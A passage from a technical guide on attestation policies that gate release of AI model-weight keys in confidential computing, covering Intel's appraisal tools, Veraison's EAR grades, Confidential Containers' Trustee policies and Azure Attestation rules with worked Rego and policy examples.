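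The first line of `gpus_ok` reads NVIDIA's overall result for all the GPUs in the request. The second line requires eight entries, because the overall result covers only the GPUs whose evidence the client software sent, which may be just one. The `every` block then checks each entry for matching measurements, secure boot and disabled debugging.

Intel gives an example in which the second of two GPUs, GPU-1, fails. GPU-1 has secure boot on and a valid signature on its report, and NVIDIA's signatures on the reference values for its driver and firmware are also valid. But its measurements don't match those values, and `measres` is "comparison-fail". GPU-1 meets all four conditions that Intel's sample policy applies to each GPU, because they concern only parsing and signatures. That policy rejects the machine only because the overall result is false. The version above would also reject it because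 of `measres`.

Owners with older policies have to adapt them to the multi-GPU format. In the older single-GPU request format, the GPU's claims were directly under `input.nvgpu`. Intel has deprecated that format in favour of a list of up to eight GPUs, which puts each GPU's claims under `claim_details`. A condition such as `input.nvgpu.secboot == true` then has no value, so an unchanged policy refuses a good machine.

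### Evaluating policies without Intel's cloud

Customers can also evaluate policies themselves with Intel's Appraisal Engine, which is part of Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), a set of Intel libraries for producing and checking quotes. According to the engine's developer guide (Intel, 2024), one library verifies the quote and writes its findings as a token. A second library then compares the token with the customer's policies and issues a result.

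The policies are signed JSON documents with predefined fields. An *identity policy* describes the approved virtual machine, and Intel supplies a tool that generates a draft from the machine's own report. A *platform policy* covers the processor and its patches, and someone has to write it by hand. The central fields of Intel's example with a grace period look like this, with two further accepted statuses left out:

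```json
"reference": {
  "accepted_tcb_status": ["UpToDate", "OutOfDate"],
  "platform_grace_period": 10368000,
  "collateral_grace_period": 0
}
```

The platform grace period is 120 days, written in seconds and counted from the date of the machine's patch level. The collateral grace period applies to the signed data used to check the quote, such as Intel's lists of current patch levels. Setting it to zero means this data must not have expired. Otherwise, whoever runs the check could use an old list on which an unpatched machine still counted as current.

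With these fields, common rules about patches are shorter than in Rego and need no date arithmetic, but a platform policy can express only what Intel has provided a field for. The engine handles TDX and Intel's older SGX technology but not GPUs, so the owner of the weights would need to verify NVIDIA's evidence separately and combine the two results in the key server.

A customer who runs the engine locally no longer depends on Intel's cloud service for each decision, but has to trust the computer that runs the engine. Someone who controls that computer could substitute a weaker policy. Intel therefore treats an audit of the applied policy as a security requirement whenever the appraisal runs outside a TEE, and supplies functions for authenticating the result and the policy's owner. In a public cloud, the provider would normally write and sign the platform policy, and Intel tells customers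 that they must understand and accept it. The owner of the weights would then have to review a policy written by the same company that the arrangement is meant to prevent from accessing the weights.

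## How do Veraison and the EAR format turn many checks into one graded result?

Intel's token gives the hash of a TDX machine's initial memory as `tdx_mrtd`. AMD's SEV-SNP report has a different field for it, and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) has a "Realm Initial Measurement". The vendors also report debug settings and patch levels differently. An owner who rents all three kinds of machine has to write three sets of conditions into the release policy and revise them whenever a vendor changes its format.

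*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common vocabulary, AR4SI. It is a draft from the IETF working group behind RFC 9334. The verifier translates each vendor's claims into a few standard judgements, and the key server reads only those. Veraison, an open-source verifier project, puts these judgements into a signed token called an EAR (EAT Attestation Result). EAT stands for Entity Attestation Token, an IETF format for signed claims.

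### Eight facets

AR4SI divides trustworthiness into eight facets, which the draft calls "trustworthiness claims". The verifier gives each facet an integer with a fixed meaning. These are some of the values:

| Facet | Affirming | Warning | Contraindicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| `instance-identity` | 2: known device, no known compromise | none specific to this facet | 97: unknown device that the verifier should know |
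| `configuration` | 2: known and approved | 32: exposes known vulnerabilities | 96: exposes unacceptable vulnerabilities |
| `executables` | 2: only approved code, during and after boot | 33: unrecognised code in memory | 96: contraindicated code in memory |
| `file-system` | 2: only approved files | 32: unrecognised files | 96: contraindicated files |
| `hardware` | 2: genuine chip and firmware | 32: genuine, with known vulnerabilities | 97: unknown hardware that the verifier should know |
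| `runtime-opaque` | 2: encrypted memory, hidden from the host | 32: isolated from other guests, but not encrypted against the host's administrator | 96: memory unacceptably visible |
| `storage-opaque` | 2: stored secrets encrypted with hardware-protected keys | 32: encrypted without such keys | 96: some secrets unencrypted |
| `sourced-data` | 2: input only from attested systems in good standing | 32: input from unattested systems | 96: input from contraindicated systems |

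Some generic values apply to every facet, such as 99 for evidence that fails its cryptographic check.

The band matters more than the size of the number:

| Band | Standard values | Values a verifier may define itself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0: not enough evidence; 1: unknown elements in the evidence; −1: verifier malfunction | |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | −2 to −32 |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | −33 to −96 |
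| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | −97 to −128 |

A policy that uses `executables < 32` to accept every affirming value also accepts 0, which means the verifier reached no conclusion, and −100, which is contraindicated. Listing the acceptable values avoids this.

A facet has only one value, so the verifier looks for the worst applicable band first. If the machine has both approved and contraindicated code in memory, `executables` is 96.

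Two values in the same band can still differ in ways that matter to the owner of the weights. For `executables`, 2 and 3 are both affirming, but 2 means that only approved code was loaded during and after boot, while 3 covers only the boot process. A machine with the value 3 may have loaded an unapproved program after it started.

### From facets to a status

*EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026), the draft that defines EAR, adds a status for each component of the machine. This status is one of the four bands and cannot be better than the component's worst value. An optional status for the whole machine cannot be better than the worst component's status.

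Suppose the rented machine has outdated CPU firmware but is otherwise in order:

| Component | `instance-identity` | `executables` | `hardware` | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU and virtual machine | 2 | 3 | 32 | warning |
| GPU | 2 | no claim | 2 | affirming |
| Whole machine | | | | warning |

The results aren't averaged, so the GPU's good result can't offset the firmware's poor one. If the provider installs an update and `hardware` becomes 2, the CPU and the whole machine are rated affirming too.

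The GPU's status is affirming even though the verifier made no claim about its executables. One of the draft's examples has the same gap where it is more dangerous. It describes an Arm machine with two components, "CCA Platform" for the underlying platform and "CCA Realm" for the customer's confidential workload. The realm's status is affirming, but only its `instance-identity` facet has a value. Fossati and colleagues explain that the platform's verifier may not know the workload's reference values, in which case the relying party has to complete the appraisal.

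A key server that reads only the status would therefore release the key to the weights to any software on a genuine Arm machine, including an attacker's. Veraison's library for the Go programming language also ignores facets in the "none" band when it computes the status, according to *ear* (2025). That band includes −1, so a verifier malfunction on one facet doesn't lower an affirming status.

The rule that Voit and colleagues suggest for relying parties avoids the problem. The relying party names its mandatory facets and requires an affirming value for each. It can also name facets that disqualify a machine if they are contraindicated. For the weights, a release policy could look like this:

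```rego
package release
default allow := false
allow if {
    cpu := input.submods.cpu
    gpu := input.submods.gpu
    cpu.ear_status == "affirming"
    gpu.ear_status == "affirming"
    cpu.ear_trustworthiness_vector.executables in {2, 3}
    cpu.ear_trustworthiness_vector.hardware == 2
    gpu.ear_trustworthiness_vector.hardware == 2
}
```

Here `input` holds the contents of a token whose signature the key server has already checked. The policy refuses the request if a facet is missing or if the token has no GPU component. The overall status wouldn't reveal a missing GPU, because it covers only the components in the token.

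### What an EAR token contains

Most of the CPU's entry in the example would look like this:

```json
"submods": {
  "cpu": {
    "ear_status": "warning",
    "ear_trustworthiness_vector": {
      "instance-identity": 2, "executables": 3, "hardware": 32
    },
    "ear_appraisal_policy_ids": ["policy:CVM/340d22f7"]
  }
}
```

`submods` has one entry per component, and the "trustworthiness vector" is the set of facet values. The verifier chooses the label for each entry, here "cpu", and should publish its naming scheme. A release policy written for one verifier's labels may not match any entries in another verifier's token.

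An entry can also contain two groups of more detailed claims. `ear_attester_claims` holds claims from the evidence, which can include the original measurement. `ear_verifier_claims` holds facts the verifier added, such as a product's certification.

The token records when the verifier issued it and which software build the verifier was running. It can also include an expiry time and two nonces. The top-level nonce shows that the result is fresh, and the nonce in a component's entry shows that the evidence is fresh. A verifier can include the complete original evidence, which lets an auditor repeat the appraisal but may reveal identifying details about the machine.

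Veraison puts the TEE's attested public key in a Veraison-specific extension, `ear_veraison_key_attestation`. Recipients must ignore claims they don't recognize, so those that don't know this extension can still read the token but might not find the key.

### How Veraison produces the result

Veraison handles each type of evidence with separate code, which it calls a scheme. Veraison describes the main path, and the policy stage comes near the end:

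1. **Provisioning.** Manufacturers and software suppliers submit reference values and trust anchors, the keys or certificates against which Veraison checks signatures.
2. **Parsing.** A machine or a key server submits evidence, so both the passport and the background-check model work. The scheme extracts the claims.
3. **Lookup.** The scheme uses these claims to find the right trust anchor and reference values in Veraison's store.
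4. **First appraisal.** The scheme checks the signature, compares the claims with the reference values and fills in the facets.
5. **Customer policy.** If the customer has an active policy for this scheme, OPA evaluates it and may change the result.
6. **Token.** Veraison signs the result as an EAR.

The owner of the weights first needs a Veraison scheme for the rented hardware. A November 2024 list, *scheme* (2024), covers Arm's platform for small devices, Arm CCA, several schemes based on TPMs (separate security chips) and one other device standard. It includes none for TDX, SEV-SNP or NVIDIA GPUs. The owner could write one as a plugin, but that means writing the verification code as well as a policy. The Veraison project also says its reference implementations are not of production quality.

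The key server needs Veraison's public key to check the token's signature. A tutorial by the chip designer Arm, *Use the verification service*, shows a sample reply in which a Veraison service provides its public key and lists the evidence formats it accepts. The same key appears as an example in Veraison's library documentation, which also prints the matching private key, so anyone can use that private key to sign a token with the status "affirming". An operator has to replace such a key pair before any key server relies on it.

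### The policy stage

Policies in Veraison are meant for checks that a scheme doesn't make. Veraison's *policy* (2025) gives the example of rejecting evidence that is valid under the scheme. For the weights, the scheme might confirm that the machine is genuine but make no claim about its software. The owner's policy could then compare the measurement with the approved image and set `executables` to 3 if they match and 96 if they don't.

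A policy can also improve a result, because it may overwrite the status and any facet. A badly written policy can therefore change a machine's result from contraindicated to affirming, and the key server would receive the same grades as for a machine that passed the checks.

Veraison stores each policy under a key made of the customer's ID, the scheme and a name, for example `0:PSA_IOT:opa`. The name is always the policy engine's, so each customer has only one active policy per scheme. An owner with two models on the same kind of machine therefore can't give each model its own active policy, and has to separate them in the key server's release policy.

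Veraison's policy store keeps several versions of a policy, each with its own UUID. One version can be active, and it isn't necessarily the latest. Veraison has separate functions for listing the latest versions and for fetching the active one, so an auditor who reads only the list may check rules that Veraison doesn't apply. When an operator uploads a policy, Veraison typically checks only its syntax.

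If no version is active, a request for the active policy returns the error "no active policy for key". Veraison's documentation doesn't specify whether the service then stops or issues the scheme's appraisal unchanged. But its format for policy IDs does allow for a result without a customer policy:

- `policy:PSA_IOT` means that only the scheme judged the evidence.
- `policy:PSA_IOT/340d22f7...` means that the policy version with this UUID also ran.

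Malformed output from the engine also causes an error. Veraison defines separate errors for a missing status and a missing trustworthiness vector, but again its documentation doesn't specify whether the customer still gets a token. As with Intel's tokens, the key server can protect itself in all these cases by requiring the policy's ID, in this case the full ID, including the UUID. When the owner activates a new version of the policy, the release policy needs the new UUID.

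### What a common scale gains and loses

With this approach, an owner who adds AMD machines to a fleet of Intel ones can keep the same release policy, provided the verifier supports both and labels their components in the same way. The hardware-specific rules move to the verifier.

The graded result loses the most detail on the check that matters most for the weights. An affirming value for `executables`, like a bare "compliant", doesn't identify the image. The owner can put the image comparison in the verifier's policy, as in the example above. If the key server instead compares the measurement in `ear_attester_claims`, the release policy again depends on each vendor's claim names.

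Verifiers can also grade the same fact differently. Voit and colleagues define the values but leave the logic for assigning them to each verifier, which is supposed to publish the kinds of evaluation it performs. Suppose a machine runs an image whose hash is on nobody's list, and all its other facets are affirming:

| How the verifier treats the unknown image | `executables` | Best possible status |
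|---|---|---|
| It has no reference values for images and makes no claim | 0 or absent | affirming |
| It considers the code unrecognised | 33 | warning |
| Its policy contraindicates all unlisted code | 96 | contraindicated |

The draft's definitions leave room for all three. The owner therefore can't switch verifiers on the assumption that "affirming" will mean the same thing.

Debug mode is another uncertain case, because AR4SI has no specific value for it. One implementer might record it under `configuration` and another under `runtime-opaque`. The draft also lets a verifier omit `runtime-opaque` for confidential virtual machines, on the grounds that a valid hardware signature implies encrypted memory. But a machine in debug mode can also produce a valid signature. Before relying on the grades, the owner should submit evidence from a debug machine and see which facet changes.

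### Status of the drafts

Neither AR4SI nor EAR had become a standard by its May 2026 version. An IETF draft lapses after six months unless a new version replaces it, and the stated expiry dates were 19 November 2026 for AR4SI and 27 November for EAR. Version 9 of AR4SI, which Voit and colleagues posted in August 2025, expired in February 2026, and version 10 followed in May. The working group adopted EAR in April 2025, according to the IETF's document history. EAR builds on AR4SI and is listed as "Waiting for Referenced Document". In both drafts, the security considerations section contains only placeholder text.

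The format has also changed. The 2025 version of Veraison's Go library writes `ear.status`, while the current draft uses `ear_status`. The draft contains a sample Rego policy that reads the new name and a sample token that still uses the old one. If OPA applies that policy to that token, the status is undefined and the rule returns nothing instead of the successful result shown in the draft. A key server should therefore check the token's `eat_profile`, which identifies the format version, before it evaluates any rule.

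## How does the Confidential Containers key broker decide which secrets to release?

Trustee, the server side of Confidential Containers, issues tokens in the EAR format, as Veraison does, but it also stores the secrets and decides who gets them. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes one validated design for confidential GPU workloads in which Red Hat's build of Trustee handles attestation and key release.

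### Three services and three policies

According to Confidential Containers' *Architecture*, Trustee includes the key broker, the attestation service and a reference value provider service that supplies the known-good values. The key broker can hold the secrets itself or fetch them from an external key store.

The attestation service applies an attestation policy, and the key broker applies a resource policy. The attestation policy depends on how the guest boots, because that determines which measurement covers which software. The resource policy depends on the workload and the secret it requests. Most users can keep the default attestation policy, load their own reference values and write only a resource policy.

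A third policy, the agent policy, applies inside the guest. Confidential Containers uses Kata Containers, which runs each pod (a group of containers deployed together) in its own virtual machine. The untrusted host sends instructions, such as to start a container, to a program in that machine called the Kata agent. The agent policy restricts which instructions the agent carries out.

| Policy | Where it runs | What it evaluates | Result | Question for the model weights |
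|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation policy | Attestation service | Claims and reference values | EAR grades | Is this an approved guest image on approved hardware? |
| Resource policy | Key broker | The token and the path of the secret | Allow or deny | May this guest have this model's key? |
| Agent policy | Inside the guest | An instruction from the host | Allow or deny | May the host run a command beside the weights? |

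Authors write all three in Rego.

If the guest has a GPU, the client software collects the GPU's evidence first and puts a hash of it in the CPU's signed report, so nobody can remove or swap the GPU's evidence in transit. Trustee's tokens label the CPU's entry `cpu0` and the GPU's entry `gpu0`.

### How the attestation policy grades a guest

Red Hat's *Trustee 값, 정책 및 시크릿 구성*, a Korean manual page on configuring Trustee, prints a complete attestation policy. It gives every guest poor grades at the start and improves them only if the evidence matches. For an AMD guest, the part about software is:

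```rego
default executables := 33
executables := 3 if {
    input.snp.measurement in data.reference.snp_launch_measurement
}
```

Here `data.reference` holds the reference values. If the measurement isn't on the list, or if there is no list, `executables` stays at 33, the AR4SI value for unrecognised code. The policy grades two other facets in the same way:

| Facet | Starting value | AMD SEV-SNP guest | Intel TDX guest |
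|---|---|---|---|
| `executables` | 33, warning | 3 if the launch measurement is on the list | 3 if `rtmr_1` and `rtmr_2` are on their lists |
| `hardware` | 97, contraindicated | 2 if four firmware and microcode versions are on their lists | 2 if the quote has the right type and vendor, and the TDX module and `mr_td` match |
| `configuration` | 36, warning | 2 if debugging and migration are off and six other settings match; 3 if only the first two conditions hold | 2 if debugging is off and the enabled CPU features match |

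The same fault can receive different grades on Intel and AMD machines. On Intel machines, `mr_td` covers the virtual firmware, and this policy counts it towards `hardware`, so a guest with altered firmware keeps the `hardware` value 97 and is contraindicated. On AMD machines, the launch measurement covers both the firmware and the kernel but affects only `executables`, so the same alteration gives an `executables` value of 33, which is a warning.

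The AMD rule also checks firmware versions against a list rather than a minimum. If the cloud provider installs a newer, safer version, `hardware` falls to 97 until the owner of the weights adds that version to the list. For Intel machines, the checks on patch status and security advisories are commented out, so they have no effect unless someone enables them.

The attestation policy printed in Red Hat's manual only assigns scores, although the manual states that attestation succeeds only if all values match. A guest that matches none of the values can still get a token with poor scores, and then only the resource policy can keep the key from that guest.

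Red Hat's manual for version 1.11 of its sandboxed containers product keeps the starting values of 33, 97 and 36. The good values have changed since. In a token that Red Hat (2026) published in May for an Intel guest with an NVIDIA GPU, the three facets have these values:

| Device | `executables` | `hardware` | `configuration` | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cpu0` | 4 | 2 | 2 | affirming |
| `gpu0` | 3 | 2 | 3 | affirming |

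The other five facets are 0 for both devices, meaning that the verifier made no judgement.

A resource policy that accepts only 2 or 3 for `executables` would refuse this guest, although 4 is also in the affirming band. An owner who wants to test individual facets should first look at a token from their own installation, because the version number of the download doesn't reliably show what is running. NVIDIA warns that the Docker configuration in Trustee 0.21.0 fetches the newest service images rather than the ones built for 0.21.0.

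The owner doesn't need to supply reference values for the GPU, because Red Hat's build, like Intel's service, relies on NVIDIA to compare the GPU's measurements with reference values. The GPU's attestation policy then converts NVIDIA's results into grades.

### "Affirming" and "not contraindicated"

A resource policy can accept only guests whose status is affirming, or any guest whose status isn't contraindicated. A device's status can't be better than its worst grade, so the default values show how these two rules differ. The table covers five AMD guests under the policy Red Hat publishes.

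| Guest | `executables` | `hardware` | `configuration` | Status | Test: `!= "contraindicated"` | Test: `== "affirming"` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved image, debugging off | 3 | 2 | 2 | affirming | release | release |
| Modified image | 33 | 2 | 2 | warning | **release** | refuse |
| Approved image, debugging on | 3 | 2 | 36 | warning | **release** | refuse |
| Approved image, unlisted firmware version | 3 | 97 | 2 | contraindicated | refuse | refuse |
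| No reference values loaded, debugging off | 33 | 97 | 3 | contraindicated | refuse | refuse |

The modified image's grade of 33 is only a warning, so a broker using the weaker test releases the key. It also releases the key to a guest in debug mode.

The key broker can release the key to a client without a TEE. Trustee has a "sample attester" that produces fake evidence for testing, and the printed policy has rules for grading it. If someone loads matching reference values for a test and forgets to remove them, fake evidence gets 3 for `executables`, 2 for `hardware` and the starting value of 36 for `configuration`. The 36 counts as a warning rather than contraindicated, so the broker can still release the key.

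The February 2025 version of Confidential Containers' *Policies* advised releasing secrets only to affirmed guests, but its sample code used a weaker test, `!= "contraindicated"`. The February 2026 version uses `== "affirming"` instead.

Policies copied from the older version may still be in use. They check an entry named `cpu`, which is named `cpu0` in newer tokens, so the status is undefined and the guest receives no secrets. An operator who fixes such a policy by changing only the name restores the weaker test.

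### What the shipped defaults allow

Trustee's default resource policy doesn't use the grades. It grants every request unless the evidence comes from the sample attester. Confidential Containers acknowledges that passing this policy shows only that some TEE made the request and guarantees nothing about the software inside that TEE.

An administrator can replace the default with one command, using a tool that has four built-in policies. The table shows what each policy does if the owner has loaded reference values only for the approved image.

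| Resource policy | Fake evidence, no TEE | Genuine TEE, modified image | Genuine TEE, approved image |
|---|---|---|---|
| `--allow-all` | release | release | release |
| `--default` | refuse | **release** | release |
| `--affirming` | refuse | refuse | release |
| `--deny-all` | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The default policy therefore rejects the fake evidence in NVIDIA's introductory test, but it would release the key to an attacker who rents a genuine confidential machine. The example affirming policy in the project's documentation fixes this for the CPU but doesn't check the GPU, so the owner of the weights needs to add a condition for the GPU.

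Red Hat's *Configure* describes two ready-made profiles in the company's build. The Permissive profile, meant for development and testing, allows all requests. The Restricted profile, meant for production, requires an HTTPS certificate and a stricter resource policy. The `profileType` configuration field selects between them.

Red Hat says that under the Restricted profile, a guest receives a secret only if all AR4SI facets are affirming for both the CPU and the GPU. Taken literally, that rule would deny secrets to the guest in Red Hat's sample token, which has five facets at 0 on each device. The policy presumably checks each device's overall status, which those zeros don't affect.

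Both profiles start with an empty list of reference values. The Restricted profile refuses to release secrets in that state, because `executables` can't improve without reference values. The empty list has no visible effect under the Permissive profile, so a deployment can appear to work before anyone has specified an approved image. A resource policy in Red Hat's 1.11 manual is just as open, because it sets `allow` to true by default even though it tests for an affirming status.

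### One path for AMD guests and another for Intel guests

Each secret has a path with three parts: a repository, a type and a tag. Suppose the owner runs a large model on AMD machines and a small one on Intel machines, and stores the keys at `models/key/large` and `models/key/small`. This resource policy keeps them apart:

```rego
package policy
import rego.v1

default allow := false

cpu := input.submods.cpu0
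gpu := input.submods.gpu0
evidence := cpu["ear.veraison.annotated-evidence"]

devices_ok if {
    cpu["ear.status"] == "affirming"
    gpu["ear.status"] == "affirming"
}

allow if {
    data.plugin == "resource"
    data["resource-path"] == ["models", "key", "large"]
    devices_ok
    evidence.snp
}

allow if {
    data.plugin == "resource"
    data["resource-path"] == ["models", "key", "small"]
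    devices_ok
    evidence.tdx
}
```

The token is in `input`, but the key broker puts the requested path in `data`. Names with a dot or hyphen, such as `ear.status`, need brackets and quotation marks.

The last line of each `allow` rule checks the type of machine. The token lists the CPU's detailed claims under `snp` for AMD or `tdx` for Intel, and the line succeeds if the group it names exists. An Intel guest that requests `models/key/large` meets every condition except this one, so it doesn't receive the key. If the GPU's evidence is missing, `gpu` has no value and both rules fail.

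The condition on `data.plugin` limits the policy to stored secrets. Plugins in the key broker can also generate secrets or forward requests to other key stores, and the broker applies the same resource policy to every plugin.

The project's documentation has a similar example that tests `data["resource-path"][1]` and describes this as a check on the repository. Rego counts from zero, so position 1 is the type, the middle part of the path. Comparing the whole path avoids this problem. The example also names its rule `allowed`, whereas the project's other policies use `allow`. If the key broker reads only `allow`, a policy copied from the example never grants anything.

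Another of the project's examples reads the `executables` grade from `ear.status.executables`. Red Hat's sample token has that grade under `ear.trustworthiness-vector`, so the condition would also refuse every guest.

Azure's confidential machines may need separate rules. The attestation policy reads their claims under the names `azsnpvtpm` and `aztdxvtpm`, and if the token uses the same names, the policy above rejects these machines. A machine with several GPUs should have an entry for each, and the policy would have to require all of them. In May 2026, Red Hat's product supported one confidential GPU per pod and one type of CPU per cluster, so the owner would need two clusters for these two models.

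### Why an affirming guest can still be the wrong one

With this approach, Red Hat supplies a standard guest image and publishes its measurements. The guest starts from this image and then downloads a container that holds the owner's software, including the program that uses the weights. The container isn't part of the measured image, so an affirming grade for `executables` covers the standard image but doesn't identify the container.

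The hosting company could therefore start the same image on genuine hardware and run its own container there to request `models/key/large`. Both devices would be rated "affirming", so the policy above would release the key.

The agent policy can prevent this. Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* gives an example that blocks all containers except one. Adapted to the weights, with the hash shortened, its main part would be:

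```rego
package agent_policy
default ExecProcessRequest := false
default CreateContainerRequest := false
CreateContainerRequest if {
    some storage in input.storages
    storage.source == "registry.example/inference@sha256:e56797"
}
```

`ExecProcessRequest` controls whether the host can run a command in a container, and `CreateContainerRequest` controls which containers it can start. Other rules cover copying files and downloading images. The condition in the example holds if at least one storage entry in the host's request has the approved source, so a request that also has an unapproved entry still meets it. Confidential Containers recommends using `genpolicy` to write a fuller policy from the pod's deployment file, and tells users to review the result.

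If nobody supplies an agent policy, the default allows every instruction. Red Hat's *Deploying confidential containers on Azure* warns against using this default in production. Confidential-devhub's workshop guide, *Configure the Trustee operator*, points out that hiding the output of commands doesn't stop the host from running them. One of those commands could send the weights to another server.

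### How init-data ties the agent policy to the evidence

The agent policy reaches the guest through the host, which has a motive to change it. Confidential Containers handles this with init-data, a text file that contains the agent policy, the address of Trustee and other settings:

1. The owner writes the file and computes its hash.
2. The host passes the file to the guest and sets a special field in the hardware to the hash when it starts the machine.
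3. Software in the guest hashes the file again. If the result differs from the field, the pod doesn't start.
4. The processor includes the field in its signed evidence.
5. The attestation service checks the file against the evidence and puts both the hash and the file's contents in the token.
6. The resource policy compares the hash with the one the owner computed.

The sixth step is essential. A host that changes both the file and the hash passes all the earlier checks, because the two still agree. The owner of the weights should therefore add a line such as this to each `allow` rule, with the full hash:

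```rego
evidence.init_data == "3e6191"
```

The expected value depends on the platform, because the fields have different lengths. *Initdata Specification*, the project's definition of the format, sets the rules for fitting the hash into the field. The specification cuts off the end of a hash that is too long and adds zeros to one that is too short:

| Hash algorithm in the file | AMD SEV-SNP, `HOSTDATA`, 32 bytes | Intel TDX, `MR_CONFIG_ID`, 48 bytes |
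|---|---|---|
| SHA-256, 32 bytes | complete hash | hash followed by 16 zero bytes |
| SHA-384, 48 bytes | first 32 bytes only | complete hash |

In Red Hat's sample token for an Intel guest, the padding appears as 32 hexadecimal zeros at the end of the hash. The hash covers the file exactly as written, so the same settings give different values in JSON and in TOML, another text format. An entry in Red Hat's issue tracker shows how to check the hash by unpacking the init-data from a pod's deployment file and hashing it with SHA-384. The result in that entry matches the value in the token.

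Init-data isn't confidential, because the host can read the file. The workshop guide lists a cryptographic authentication key as one of the things the file can contain. A public key is safe there, but the host could read a private key before attestation begins.

The init-data file can also distinguish workloads that share a guest image. In confidential-devhub's *Restrict resource access in Trustee*, two pods have init-data files with different `pod_name` values and therefore different hashes, so a resource policy can release a separate secret to each pod. The policy could also read individual settings from the token instead of comparing the hash, so that it doesn't need updating after every small change. But a policy that checked only the pod's name would accept a file supplied by the host with the same `pod_name` and an agent policy that allows everything.

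Azure machines with a virtual TPM have no such field in their evidence. Software in the guest instead adds the hash to PCR 8, one of the TPM's platform configuration registers, which accumulate measurements. The register starts as 32 zero bytes, so its expected value is

SHA-256(32 zero bytes followed by the SHA-256 hash of the file).

The owner stores this as a reference value, and the attestation policy has to compare it with the register. Red Hat's 1.11 manual describes its policy as checking PCRs 3, 8, 9, 11 and 12. The rule for Intel machines on Azure checks all five, but the rule for AMD machines checks only the launch measurement and PCR 11. An AMD guest can therefore get 3 for `executables` with any init-data, even if the owner has stored a reference value for PCR 8, unless someone also adds a condition that uses that value.

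The workshop guide instead uses image signatures to restrict which containers can run. Its agent policy lets the host start any container, but the init-data file also points to an image signature policy, which Trustee releases after attestation. The guest then accepts only images from one location that have a valid signature from a particular key. The owner can therefore publish new versions without changing the init-data, but the host can choose any signed image from that location, including an old version with a known flaw.

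`veritas`, Red Hat's tool for generating reference values, takes the init-data file as an input, which suggests that newer attestation policies also check it. The owner can find out whether their own policies do by changing one harmless line in the file, starting a pod with the approved image and requesting a test secret. If Trustee releases the secret, neither policy checks the init-data.

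## How are rules written in the Azure Attestation policy language?

Azure Attestation is the verifier Microsoft runs for its own cloud. It accepts evidence from AMD SEV-SNP virtual machines, Intel SGX enclaves (protected areas inside a single program), machines with a TPM, and enclaves that Windows isolates through virtualization-based security (VBS). It uses its own policy language rather than Rego. The policy engine starts with a flat list of claims and goes through the rules from top to bottom, and a rule can add claims that later rules can use.

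The owner of the weights has to create their own instance of the service, because Microsoft doesn't apply customer policies on the shared instance in each Azure region. An instance has one policy for each type of evidence, so two models on the same kind of machine have to share a policy or use separate instances. The four types in Microsoft's command-line tool are `SgxEnclave`, `OpenEnclave`, `Tpm` and `SevSnpVm`.

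### Claims, conditions and actions

In Microsoft's *Claim and claim rules*, a claim has four properties. `type` is its name, `value` is its content, and `valueType` states whether the content is a string, an integer or a Boolean (true or false). The fourth property, `issuer`, records where the claim came from:

- `AttestationService`: the service derived the claim from the evidence.
- `AttestationPolicy`: a rule in the policy added it.
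- `CustomClaim`: the client that asked for attestation added it.

A rule consists of conditions, an arrow and an action:

```
[type=="x-ms-sevsnpvm-is-debuggable", value==false, issuer=="AttestationService"]
    => permit();
```

Each pair of square brackets is one condition. Conditions joined by `&&` must all hold. As in Rego, a second rule with the same action expresses OR. A rule with nothing before the arrow always runs. A label in front of the brackets, such as `c:`, lets the rest of the rule refer to the matching claim. Integers allow comparisons such as `>=`, but strings and Booleans allow only `==` and `!=`.

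| Action | Effect | Section of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| `permit()` | lets the engine continue to the issuance rules | authorization |
| `deny()` | keeps it from continuing | authorization |
| `add(...)` | puts a claim in the incoming set, where later rules can read it | both |
| `issue(...)` | puts a claim in the incoming set and in the token | issuance |
| `issueproperty(...)` | sets a property of the token, such as its lifetime | issuance |

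The lifetime property applies to TPM and VBS evidence. Microsoft's *Claim sets* gives a default of one day and a maximum of one year, so a carelessly long lifetime would let a machine present a very old result. A Microsoft FAQ gives a lifetime of eight hours that cannot be changed. That matches the sample token for a confidential virtual machine in Microsoft's *What is guest attestation for confidential VMs?*, which expires exactly 28,800 seconds after issue.

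### Rules that refuse and rules that only describe

The engine evaluates the authorization rules first. If no rule permits the request, attestation fails and the client receives an error instead of a token. The issuance rules then add claims to the token, but Microsoft states that issuance rules can't cause attestation to fail.

A check in the issuance section therefore doesn't stop a machine from getting a token. In the first sample in Microsoft's *Examples of an attestation policy for TPM endpoint*, the authorization section permits every request. The only issuance rule tests six claims, including secure boot, and issues `PlatformAttested` if all six are true. A machine with secure boot off still gets a signed token, but without `PlatformAttested`. A key server that checks only the signature would release the key to that machine, as with Intel's tokens.

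The owner has to move the six conditions in front of `permit()` to refuse such a machine a token. Authorization rules can use `add` for intermediate results but not `issue`. One of Microsoft's samples breaks this restriction by using `issue` in the authorization section to create a claim that its `permit()` rule depends on. An owner who copies the sample should replace `issue` with `add`.

*Claim and claim rules* doesn't specify what happens if one rule permits and another denies. A policy that uses only `permit()` avoids this conflict, and it doesn't need `deny()` because a machine that satisfies no rule fails anyway.

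### One policy, rule by rule

Suppose the owner rents an AMD machine on Azure and writes this policy, with the hash shortened:

```
version=1.0;
authorizationrules
{
    [type=="x-ms-sevsnpvm-microcode-svn", value>=50, issuer=="AttestationService"]
        => add(type="patched", value=true);

    [type=="patched", value==true, issuer=="AttestationPolicy"] &&
    [type=="x-ms-sevsnpvm-is-debuggable", value==false, issuer=="AttestationService"] &&
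    [type=="x-ms-sevsnpvm-launchmeasurement", value=="c71e04", issuer=="AttestationService"]
        => permit();
};
issuancerules
{
    m:[type=="x-ms-sevsnpvm-launchmeasurement", issuer=="AttestationService"]
        => issue(type="approvedFirmware", value=m.value);

    => issue(type="ruleVersion", value=7);
};
```

The service parses the evidence into three claims that matter here: microcode version 55, debugging off and measurement "c71e04". The table shows what each rule adds.

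| Step | Added to the incoming set | Added to the token by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | `microcode-svn` = 55, `is-debuggable` = false, `launchmeasurement` = "c71e04", all from `AttestationService` | nothing |
| Rule 1: 55 is at least 50 | `patched` = true, from `AttestationPolicy` | nothing |
| Rule 2: all three conditions hold | nothing; the engine may continue | nothing |
| Rule 3 | `approvedFirmware` = "c71e04" | `approvedFirmware` = "c71e04" |
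| Rule 4 | `ruleVersion` = 7 | `ruleVersion` = 7 |

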